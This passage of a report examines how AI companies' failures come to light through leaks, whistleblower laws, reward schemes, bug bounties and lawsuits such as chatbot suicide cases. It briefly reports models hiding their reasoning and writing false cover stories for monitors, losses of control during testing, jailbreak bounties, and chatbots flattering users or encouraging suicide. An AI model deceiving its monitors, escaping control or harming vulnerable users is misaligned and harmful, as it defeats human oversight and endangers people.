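Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and said it had removed them after Reuters asked. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that so many departments had approved the document. Meta did not release the revised rules, so outsiders could not check the correction. A senator opened an investigation the next day, and by the end of the month Meta had promised to train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

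Documents also exposed how OpenAI kept former employees quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He refused, putting at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). According to the San Francisco Public Press, William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, later told a Senate committee that people who signed could not reveal that they had done so. The public therefore could not tell whether a former employee was staying silent because of an agreement or simply had no complaints.

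The news site Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the threat to do so. Vox then published company documents containing such terms, including some that Altman had signed. He may not have read every clause, but his signature shows that the terms had approval at the top. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

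### Warnings without documents

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed. Six of the 13 withheld their names, a slightly larger share than among the employees in the fraud study.

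The letter showed that some insiders were worried and felt unable to speak, but it disclosed no specific failure, so it could not show that any system was dangerous. The documents from the previous month made the insiders' complaint about contracts much more credible.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had a larger political effect. Coxon had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and his letter received more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) relays a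 report that the resignation was the main motive for Senate talks on an AI safety bill. The letter and the colleague's agreement are good evidence of what some researchers believe, but the number of views doesn't help to show whether they are right.

*AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios article by Mills (2026), draws on interviews with more than two dozen people who described concerns about unreleased models. They said many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. In internal tests, some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house or stop training new ones.

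Given the number of sources, Axios probably did not rely on one disgruntled employee, but that number doesn't show how many employees share the concern. Some sources worked outside the two companies, and people who heard the same internal presentation do not provide independent evidence for its claims. The transcripts and test results would show how often, and under what conditions, the models hid their reasoning.

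The replies that Mills quotes do not dispute the sources' account. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. These replies support the general picture of companies struggling with safety, but not each claim about the models' behaviour.

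### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Constantin writes that OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

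The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although he regarded talking to METR as his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI reasoning monitorable and, according to the researchers' letter, was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI told Balesni it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes.

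Korbak and Balesni do not dispute that they dealt with outside safety groups. The disagreement is over what the researchers shared and whether they followed the company's procedures. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can do an assigned job and still break a rule about how to do it. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policies to decide. Using disappearing messages does not prove a leak, since many people use them for ordinary privacy. But the setting may have erased evidence that could have cleared the researchers.

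SB 53 would probably not have protected employees who shared information with METR or Redwood Research, because the law does not cover disclosures to either organization. An employee who works with outside evaluators should therefore get written permission that specifies what to share and how.

The dispute has revealed little about OpenAI's models. The three researchers fear it will discourage other employees, and it may, because even people who believe the company can see that contact with an evaluator carries a risk. The Democrats who wrote to Altman asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

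### Dangers that break no law

Suppose an engineer discovers that a model gives advice likely to kill 20 people, and no law prohibits releasing the model. In most US states, the general whistleblower law would not protect the engineer if they warned the government. New York's would, because it covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A federal law uses the same standard but applies only to government employees.

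SB 53 extends California's whistleblower protection to some dangers that break no law, but it would not cover the engineer's warning. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's control. LawAI warns that few people can estimate such harms confidently in advance, so even covered employees may stay silent.

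It is also unclear which employees count as safety staff. Contractors do not count, although AI companies often hire them to test models. An earlier draft covered contractors and board members, but legislators narrowed the bill between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before it passed. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

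The Public Press compared SB 53 with laws for aviation, cars and railways and found it weaker on every measure. The comparison goes too far when it marks warnings given before any harm occurs as unprotected, since SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic risk in advance. But the newspaper points out that the law does not stop a company from taking back shares, which is the threat Kokotajlo faced.

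An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, and SB 53 makes these suits easier to win by shifting much of the burden of proof to the employer. The state's fine is only $10,000 per violation, at most 0.002 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would cover reports of any substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it on 15 May 2025. It would offer reinstatement and back pay, and stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, two of its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also has a section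 on retaliation.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

Even if it passes, the bill would leave gaps. AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants it to ban contracts that discourage reporting and to protect people who go public when other routes have failed or the danger is imminent. The fraud study also suggests that legal protection alone may not persuade many more employees to speak, and some laws also pay those who do.

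### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A document that explains how an agent escaped a test could help an attacker, and internal logs may contain customers' private conversations. A competitor could also gain years of expensive research from a few leaked files. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly against companies. Even the Right to Warn letter accepted that companies should be able to protect their trade secrets.

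Leaks can also make companies less willing to investigate themselves. In 2021 Zuckerberg argued that attacking companies for studying their effects would teach them that it was safer not to look. Four current and former Meta employees told Congress in 2025 that, weeks after Haugen's leak, the company had given its lawyers more control over sensitive research. Meta denied suppressing research. If the employees are right, Zuckerberg's warning was accurate, but Meta chose to respond that way.

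These arguments are strongest for technical details that others could misuse or copy. They are much weaker for evidence that a company broke a public promise, which a reporter can usually publish without revealing how a model works. A regulator can receive the full document while the public sees only the relevant passages.

### Employees and the five tests

Employees sometimes reveal a failure, but more often they reveal the decisions behind one. Outsiders had already seen how Meta's chatbots behaved before the company's rules for them leaked. In contrast, only people who had received OpenAI's exit agreements knew what they contained.

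Documents can establish a fact even when the company dislikes the conclusion. Meta and Facebook accepted that their documents were genuine but disputed what they meant. A warning without documents mainly shows that the speaker is worried, though agreement among many well-placed people is a good reason to investigate.

Leaks are usually poor evidence of how common a failure is. The figure of 5.8 million XCheck users is an exception because Facebook had counted them itself. Axios's two dozen sources cannot provide a comparable figure for models that hide their reasoning.

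Employees who leak documents can show what a company knew better than users, journalists' tests or audits can. But they choose what to copy, so the public may see a memo describing a problem and miss a later one describing the fix.

In these cases, documents led the companies to make changes quickly, while warnings mostly affected politicians. OpenAI abandoned its exit agreements within a week, and Meta removed passages from its rules before Reuters published them. Coxon's letter encouraged work on a federal bill. In November 2026, California's attorney general quoted a warning by current and former OpenAI employees in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General). The complaint's count of more than 80 losses of control during testing came from OpenAI, which the attorney general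 had subpoenaed.

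## Paying people to expose wrongdoing

Laws such as SB 53 try to limit what employees lose by speaking up. Two American systems also pay people whose information helps the government recover money. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the federal government, and the SEC gives whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects for breaches of securities law.

### Suing on the government's behalf

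Lawyers call a suit under the False Claims Act a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself. Such a suit has four main steps.

1. The whistleblower finds evidence that a company knowingly took public money it had no right to, or kept money it owed. A bad product is not enough unless the company lied about it to get paid.
2. A lawyer files the complaint under seal and sends the evidence to the Justice Department. The seal keeps the suit secret, even from the company, for at least 60 days, and judges often extend it for years.
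3. The department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone but needs the department's consent to settle.
4. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The whistleblower usually gets 15 to 25 percent of the money if the department took over the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it didn't.

Normally, only the first person to file a particular claim can collect. A suit based on facts the press has already published may also fail, so an insider who wants an award should see a lawyer before talking to a journalist.

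The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports that whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in the year to September 2025. Qui tam suits, including some from earlier years, produced more than $5.3 billion of the year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. Health care accounted for $5.7 billion of that total. Not all of this money has reached the government. TAF's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) notes that the total includes judgments under appeal, including one for $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen.

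### Reporting to the SEC

An SEC whistleblower doesn't sue anyone. The agency brings the case, and the whistleblower applies for an award afterwards. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- The whistleblower must come forward voluntarily, before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the subject.
- The information must come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis, and it must contribute to a successful case.
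- The case must lead to penalties and repayments of more than $1 million.

The award is 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. If the maximum award would be no more than $5 million and the whistleblower has done nothing wrong, the SEC normally pays the full 30 percent. In other cases it pays more for important information and continuing help, and less if the whistleblower waited too long to report or took part in the misconduct. In fiscal 2025, it cut eight awards for delay.

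Most applicants for SEC whistleblower awards get nothing. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. One successful whistleblower received no payment because the SEC had not collected any money in the case.

SEC whistleblower awards have varied widely from year to year. They fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024, before dropping further in 2025, according to WNN's *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. In fiscal 2026 they rose to more than $158 million across 65 awards, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). Future awards depend on how much the agency recovers, and it obtained orders for about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026).

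### Whether money brings people forward

The best evidence that rewards work comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales, who compared health care, where employees can often bring qui tam suits, with other industries. Employees exposed 7 of 17 frauds in health care (41 percent) and 19 of 135 elsewhere (14 percent). Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, and it remained after they controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry.

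Money probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the study's list, whistleblowers filed qui tam suits in only four of the seven health-care cases. Weston Smith, a vice president at the hospital company HealthSouth, filed no suit and seems to have come forward to limit his own legal liability.

The study also checked whether rewards encourage baseless accusations. It had screened out 13 of 30 securities class actions in health care as too weak to count, or 43 percent (the published table gives 37 percent), compared with 272 of 471, or 58 percent, in other industries. Frivolous suits therefore did not appear to be more common where rewards existed. But investors filed these suits, so the comparison is weak evidence about how many employees file baseless qui tam suits.

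Other evidence suggests that raising an existing reward may do less than creating one. Many states have their own false claims laws, which can increase the reward for exposing fraud against Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Nguyen and Perez (2018) found that these laws did not increase the number of qui tam suits or change the quality of the cases. Employees could already claim a federal award, so the extra money may not have persuaded many more of them to sue.

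Even with a reward, people who report wrongdoing can end up worse off. Jim Alderson, who exposed fraud at the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and lived in five towns over the next ten years. Dyck and colleagues list his eventual award as $70 million, but few whistleblowers get close to that. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* estimates the expected award under the False Claims Act at about $140,000. It also found that rank-and-file employees bear most of the financial cost of reporting, while managers seem to lose fairly little.

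### Objections to rewards

Business groups argue that the awards are too large and encourage employees to bypass their employer's own reporting system. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) recommends capping awards at $15 million and limiting them to 10 percent for people who sue without first reporting internally. By its calculation, the $15 million cap would have saved the government at least $674 million over 25 years in the ten largest cases.

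That saving is about $27 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of the $5.3 billion that qui tam suits produced in fiscal 2025. A cap would also most weaken the incentive to report the biggest frauds, where senior employees may have the most to lose.

The concern about internal reporting is more reasonable, since a company can often fix a problem faster than a court can. But most insiders seem to report internally first. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* reports interviews with 26 people who had brought qui tam suits, 22 of them insiders. Eighteen of the 22 had first tried to resolve the matter inside the company. Forcing everyone to do so would sometimes warn the people committing the fraud. The SEC has a better compromise. It allows larger awards for people who report internally but doesn't require them to.

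Rewards might also make coworkers distrust one another. Dyck and colleagues knew of no sign of this in industries with qui tam suits but thought it needed more study, according to NBER's summary, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*.

Rewards attract some useless reports. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025. The agency can permanently bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five that year.

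Qui tam suits also face a constitutional challenge because they let private citizens enforce federal law. Li writes in *Government Control over Qui Tam Suits and Separation of Powers* that three Supreme Court justices have suggested the arrangement may be unconstitutional, and that a district court dismissed a suit on that ground. The main argument that the government remains in control is that the Justice Department can dismiss qui tam cases, but it rarely does. The challenge doesn't threaten SEC awards in the same way, because the SEC brings its own cases.

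### What an AI insider could claim

An employee who proves that a model is dangerous will receive no reward under either system unless the company has also broken a relevant law. The most likely claims are that the company misled investors or cheated a government customer.

In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a total of $400,000 for false claims about how they used AI. The total was below the $1 million threshold for whistleblower awards, so neither case could have earned one.

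A larger case followed in April 2025, when the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of defrauding investors. He had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, overseas workers completed them by hand. Nate had run out of money by then, which shows another risk for whistleblowers, who gain little from a big penalty if the SEC can't collect it.

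These companies exaggerated what their AI could do. A case about safety would need a false statement about danger, such as a developer telling investors it had run a safety test that it had skipped. The developer wouldn't have to be listed on a stock exchange, because securities law also covers private companies that sell shares.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had made employees waive their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make disclosures. SEC rules prohibit agreements that stop people from reporting to the agency, so such a waiver may not be valid.

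No prominent qui tam case seems to have concerned a dangerous AI model, but an older software case shows how one might work. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, which makes medical-records software, paid $155 million to settle claims that it had cheated on a certification test. Doctors needed certified software to receive certain federal payments. The test required the software to look up drug codes in a full database, but the Justice Department said the company had typed in only the 16 codes the test used. Brendan Delaney, a technician who had worked with the software for New York City, received about $30 million for bringing the case. A developer that rigged a model to pass a government customer's safety test could face a similar claim.

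The US reward scheme for car safety is closer to what an AI safety whistleblower would need. A 2015 law lets the road-safety regulator pay industry employees and contractors who report serious defects or violations. In 2021 it paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who gave it information about slow recalls of cars with faulty engines. Rewards can be this large because carmakers must by law report and recall dangerous cars, and the regulator can fine them heavily if they don't. A carmaker's engineer who discovers a hidden defect in driver-assistance software could use the same scheme.

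California's SB 53 gives large AI developers some safety duties and caps fines at $1 million per violation, but it offers no awards to whistleblowers. Even if the state paid them 30 percent of the fine, they would receive at most $300,000 per violation.

None of the main federal proposals of 2025 and 2026 appears to offer awards for AI safety reports. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would compensate employees for retaliation but wouldn't pay them for their information. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal, and the strengths they list are all forms of protection. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in 2025, would reward people who report illegal exports of advanced AI chips, but not someone who discovers a dangerous model.

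### When reporting pays

Suppose an insider would lose $2 million in pay and shares by reporting a fraud, whether or not the case succeeds. Success would bring a $50 million penalty and a 20 percent award:

award = 0.20 × $50 million = $10 million

break-even chance of success = $2 million ÷ $10 million = 20 percent

Reporting makes financial sense for the insider only if the chance of success is above 20 percent. If the government collects just half the penalty, the award falls to $5 million and the break-even chance rises to 40 percent. If the government collects the full penalty but a lawyer takes 40 percent of the award, the break-even chance is 33 percent. The insider may also wait years for the money.

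A $10 million award is unusually large. The average SEC award in fiscal 2026 was about $2.4 million. At that amount, a whistleblower would need an 82 percent chance of success for the expected award to cover the same loss.

If the insider has instead found a dangerous model that breaks no law, there is no penalty and so no award, but the insider still loses $2 million. The reward systems give AI employees a reason to look for fraud but do nothing to offset the cost of reporting a danger that is legal.

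### Bug bounties

AI developers also pay outsiders through bug bounties, under rules the companies set. Most of these programmes cover security flaws, such as a way to read another user's data. OpenAI opened one in April 2023 with rewards of $200 to $20,000, and later raised the maximum to $100,000. The programme excluded false answers and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Google's AI bounty programme, launched in October 2025, offered up to $30,000. It also excluded jailbreaks and harmful answers, which Google asked people to report through its products' feedback tools.

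Under exclusions like these, nobody would have earned a bounty for reporting Google's advice to put glue on pizza or GPT-4o's flattery.

Some special programmes do pay for jailbreaks. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. There are good reasons to keep a working prompt secret, but this agreement also let OpenAI decide whether the public would learn that anyone had succeeded.

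Bounties have occasionally made a failure public. In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to try to get past a new safety filter in an eight-level challenge. Four of the 339 participants completed all the levels, and one of them used a jailbreak that worked on every question. Anthropic paid $55,000 and published the results.

In 2021, Twitter (now X) ran a contest to find bias in its photo-cropping software. Bogdan Kulynych won $3,500 for showing that it favoured faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. Users had complained about racial bias in the cropping a year earlier, so the contest added evidence that a publicly known problem was wider than they had reported.

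A tester who wants to publish should read the bounty programme's confidentiality terms before submitting anything. Someone who has found a failure without signing an agreement may do better to give up the payment and report it outside the programme.

### Short sellers

Short sellers get their reward from the stock market. They borrow shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back for less. If a damaging report pushes the price from $20 to $15, someone who has sold a million borrowed shares makes $5 million before costs, even if the company broke no law.

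In April 2023 the investment firm Kerrisdale Capital, which had bet against the software company C3.ai, accused it of accounting problems. C3.ai rejected the accusations, but its shares fell by about a quarter in a day. The dispute concerned the company's accounts, not the behaviour of its AI. Short sellers also gain from exaggeration, so their evidence needs independent checking.

Insider trading rules generally prevent insiders from profiting by selling their company's shares short. Ted Beatty, who exposed misconduct at the energy company Dynegy, began shorting its shares but stopped when he realised he was breaking those rules. He then gave information to a short seller, who paid him nothing.

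### Rewards and the five tests

Rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing, but often to an authority that keeps the report secret. No AI failure seems to have first become public through a qui tam suit or an SEC award. Tips to the SEC may have brought some failures to light without outsiders knowing the source, since the SEC protects its whistleblowers' identities.

Government investigators can demand documents to check a whistleblower's claims, so a case that ends in a judgment is strong evidence. Many cases end in settlements instead, often without the company admitting anything.

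Qui tam suits can show the financial scale of a fraud, because the government has to estimate its loss, but neither these suits nor bounties measure a product's failure rate. For example, four successes among 339 people who were trying to break Anthropic's filter do not show how often it fails in ordinary use.

The False Claims Act is particularly good at revealing what a company knew, since the company is liable only if it acted knowingly. An insider therefore has to look for evidence of this knowledge from the start, while a bounty hunter usually sees only the product.

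Rewards can lead to changes at a company as well as a penalty. Under its settlement, eClinicalWorks had to offer customers free updates and accept independent oversight of its software for five years. Bounties can get a flaw fixed faster because the report goes straight to the developer, who can still choose not to fix it.

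## Lawsuits and the documents they force out

A whistleblower who brings a qui tam suit already has evidence from inside the company. Someone hurt by a product usually has only their own records, but they can sue and use discovery to demand the company's documents and question its staff under oath. Discovery is especially broad in the United States, where most lawsuits over chatbots take place.

### What becomes public at each stage

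| Stage | What happens | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiff sets out the accusations | Usually everything, but nobody has tested it |
| Motion to dismiss | The defendant argues that the case should fail even if the alleged facts are true | The legal arguments and the judge's ruling |
| Discovery | The two sides exchange documents and question witnesses | Almost nothing |
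| Later motions | Lawyers attach documents to their filings | Any document the judge doesn't seal |
| Trial | Witnesses testify and jurors see the documents | Most of the evidence, and the verdict |
| Settlement | The parties agree to end the case, at any stage | Only what is already public, unless the agreement requires more |

A legal complaint obliges a company to answer, which companies often don't do outside court. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found formal responses for 48 of the 962 cases then in the AI Incident Database, although the database's editors had been recording responses only since 2023.

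If the judge grants a motion to dismiss, the case can end before the company hands over any documents. OpenAI has filed such a motion in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. A judge who rejects a motion to dismiss has decided only that the accusations, if true, would justify a claim.

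Discovery produces the most evidence, but a protective order usually keeps it private. In the copyright case that the New York Times and other newspapers brought against OpenAI, people who see the documents may not disclose them without permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. A damning memo can therefore stay private for years, and it usually becomes public only when a lawyer attaches it to a filing or shows it to a jury.

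American courts presume that their records are open, so a company that wants a filing sealed has to give specific reasons. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to seal the ChatGPT conversations of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and a US law on stored communications. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that press reports had already revealed many of the conversations. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about making weapons and explosives.

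A plaintiff who wants the public to see the evidence should plan for this from the start, beginning with a letter telling the company to preserve its logs and messages, which routine deletion may otherwise destroy. The plaintiff's lawyer can then ask for a narrow protective order, attach the most important documents to filings, and refuse any settlement that requires returning or destroying them. Journalists who are not parties to the case can also ask a court to unseal a filing.

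### Tobacco: forty years without the documents

Smokers began suing American cigarette companies in 1954. Scientists had already linked smoking to lung cancer, but the companies disputed the evidence and paid no damages for four decades. In 1988 a jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer. An appeals court overturned the award, and the family dropped the case in 1992, nine years after it began.

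The first big collection of internal papers came from a leak that lawsuits had made possible. Merrell Williams worked for a Kentucky law firm that was sorting the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson's documents to prepare the company's defence. He secretly copied about 4,000 pages, which reached journalists and a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, in 1994. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had called nicotine "an addictive drug". Brown & Williamson sued the university to get the papers back but lost, and they went online in 1995.

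Minnesota and a health insurer sued the tobacco industry in August 1994 and eventually obtained about 35 million pages through discovery. A company can hide important documents among that many pages, since a lawyer who read one page every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 50 years to read them all. The companies had also withheld many documents as confidential legal advice. The judge found that the industry had misused this protection to hide evidence and ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 of these documents.

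The companies settled in May 1998, just before the jury began deliberating. Minnesota made public access to the documents a condition of the settlement, and a national settlement that November required the companies to put their documents online. The university's archive now holds more than 14 million documents. In 2006, 52 years after the first suits and 12 years after the leak, a federal judge relied heavily on such documents when she ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

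### Horizon: proving that the computer was wrong

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now called Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office demanded repayment from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted them. More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, mostly in cases the Post Office itself brought.

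English courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters could see a shortfall but not its cause, and the Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having problems. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that could have helped them.

Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in Wales, first complained about Horizon in 2000. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of several subpostmasters in 2009, before Bates and 554 others sued as a group. Suing together let them share the cost of lawyers and computer experts. They obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. They also proved that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied.

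The Post Office settled for £57.75 million on 11 December 2019, after the trial about Horizon's reliability had finished. The judge still published his ruling five days later, 19 years after Bates's first complaint. He found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. If the Post Office had settled before the trial, other subpostmasters would have had no such ruling to use.

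Legal and funding costs took about £46 million of the settlement. The remaining £12 million or so worked out at roughly £21,000 per claimant.

The ruling helped convicted subpostmasters to appeal. In 2020 the appeals revealed that a barrister had warned the Post Office in 2013 that its main expert witness had known of bugs and had failed to tell the courts. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament cleared hundreds more people in 2024.

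### Chat logs that families already had

In the best-known chatbot cases, the evidence came from the user's own phone or account. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia's complaint quoted some of those conversations and alleged that the company had designed the app to make children dependent on it.

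Character Technologies said it was heartbroken by the death and was adding safety features. In court, it argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. The judge rejected this argument, at least at that stage, and let most of the claims proceed (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Garcia also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders. Google denied any part in designing or managing the app.

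A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that the parties had agreed to settle before the case reached a jury. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability or details of the terms in the filings. The public has Garcia's excerpts from the conversations, but no significant internal documents seem to have come out.

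Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They had found his ChatGPT conversations after he died. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

OpenAI replied in court that a full reading of the conversations showed that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. Claims Journal (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. Both sides' counts could be right, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give a dangerous answer in another. OpenAI says that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively, but it filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

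The Raines also allege that OpenAI knew of the danger. In an amended complaint, they compared published versions of the company's rules for ChatGPT and argued that it had weakened the rules on suicide. The comparison did not require discovery, but only internal messages could show why OpenAI changed the wording. Some of their claims do not depend on what the company knew. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they also rely on strict product liability, under which a product can be defective because it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

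Some plaintiffs don't have the full conversations. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions about her, as Fortune (2025) reported. Soelberg had posted videos of some of the conversations online, but the estate said OpenAI had refused to provide the rest. Soelberg's estate has brought a separate federal suit over his suicide. In April 2026 a judge allowed that suit to continue alongside the Adams estate's state case, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

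In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 12 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one court could handle the questions they share. This should save each family from fighting separately for the same internal documents. It also delayed the cases, because the judge paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). None appears to have reached trial by early December 2026.

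### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October complaints accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, although the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

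OpenAI's spokesman pointed to parental controls, break reminders and other age-based protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). He said the company would keep strengthening its safeguards and work with states on industry-wide rules.

The eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they aren't eight independent investigations. Much of their evidence was already public, including whistleblowers' statements and OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack. The suits are more likely to reveal something new in discovery. Nine state courts are involved, so a document that one judge seals may become public in another state.

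### Internal papers from Meta and OpenAI

The most revealing internal documents about chatbots to come out of a lawsuit so far are Meta's. New Mexico's attorney general sued the company in 2023, mainly over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026, just before the trial, a court released Meta's internal emails and messages about its AI companions.

Reuters reported that Meta's child-safety staff had objected in early 2024 to AI companions that could have romantic conversations involving minors. In a message that March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls and that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. The state alleged that Zuckerberg had overruled his safety staff. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and said the documents showed Zuckerberg had directed that explicit chatbots not be available to younger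 users.

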